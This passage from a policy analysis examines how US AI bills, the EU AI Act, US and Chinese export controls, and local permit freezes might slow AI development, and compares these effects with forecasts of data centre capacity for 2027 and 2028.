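Three proposals in Congress would regulate AI models rather than data centres. None had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would slow a company mainly if the government blocked one of its models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That could delay customers' access by months, but the developer might still be able to use the model in its own research while waiting for approval. If so, the law would slow sales more than it slowed the development of the next model.

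The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the speed limit that Amodei wants. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, and AI companies may have released several more generations of models by then.

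The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 94 times that many, by the highest estimate. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties add work before a release, but they don't limit how large or capable a model can be.

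In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing another part of the act, the rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would delay them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay would mostly help businesses that sell or use AI for those purposes. The proposal is evidence that European officials worry about burdening companies, but it would have little effect on how fast anyone can train a new model.

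### Export controls

US export controls slow AI development in China and may speed it up in the United States. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia will sell elsewhere any chips it can't sell in China. If Nvidia makes 100 chips and Chinese companies would have bought 20 of them, a ban leaves the total at 100 and lets American companies buy up to 20 more.

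The controls are therefore compatible with wanting American AI quickly. Some supporters also argue that a longer lead over China would give American companies time to slow down for safety. This argument holds only if the companies would use the time that way, and the leading American developers are mostly racing one another. The controls have also encouraged China to develop its own chips, which could make the restrictions less effective in the long run.

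The American government has not applied its controls on chip sales to China consistently. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue, which suggests that slowing China down was not the government's only aim.

China has begun to restrict exports as well. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreign users who reach them through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance,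 according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These measures do not stop Chinese companies from building more data centres or training better models at home.

### The effect on the total built

There is no sign yet that these obstacles have reduced the total capacity being built. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, about as much as it had built in all the years up to 2024. Forty campuses account for over 24 gigawatts of that, and most of them are more than half finished. Construction starts by American hyperscalers are also at a record high.

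SemiAnalysis expected companies to add 21 gigawatts in the United States in 2026 and 38 gigawatts in 2027, an increase of about 80%. Excluding all three projects delayed by local moratoria from the 2027 figure would still leave an increase of 70%.

These forecasts come from a firm with a commercial interest in the boom. When the firm's worldwide forecast for 2027 was 43 gigawatts, the investor Brad Gerstner guessed that companies would build only about 25. That gap of about 18 gigawatts is eight times the capacity delayed by local moratoria, so any effect of the moratoria on the total would be hard to detect. The project-by-project method also misses data centres that companies never proposed because they expected local opposition.

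Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips may become the main shortage in 2027 and 2028. If that happens, votes and laws that slow data centre construction could have a smaller effect on AI than on construction.

The restrictions could affect more of the capacity planned for 2028 than for 2027. About three quarters of the capacity due in the 20 largest states in 2027 is already under construction, but companies have not started building most of the 62 gigawatts that Barkin and colleagues expect for 2028. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of that, or about 18 gigawatts.

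If Hinojosa froze permits on taking office and lifted the freeze when new laws took effect in late summer, the freeze would last about seven months. In the worst case, every Texas project due in 2028 would slip by seven months, and more than 10 gigawatts would open in 2029 instead. The real delay would be smaller, because some projects already have their permits and others could wait for theirs without opening late. But even a quarter of the worst-case delay would exceed the delay that SemiAnalysis attributes to all the local moratoria together.
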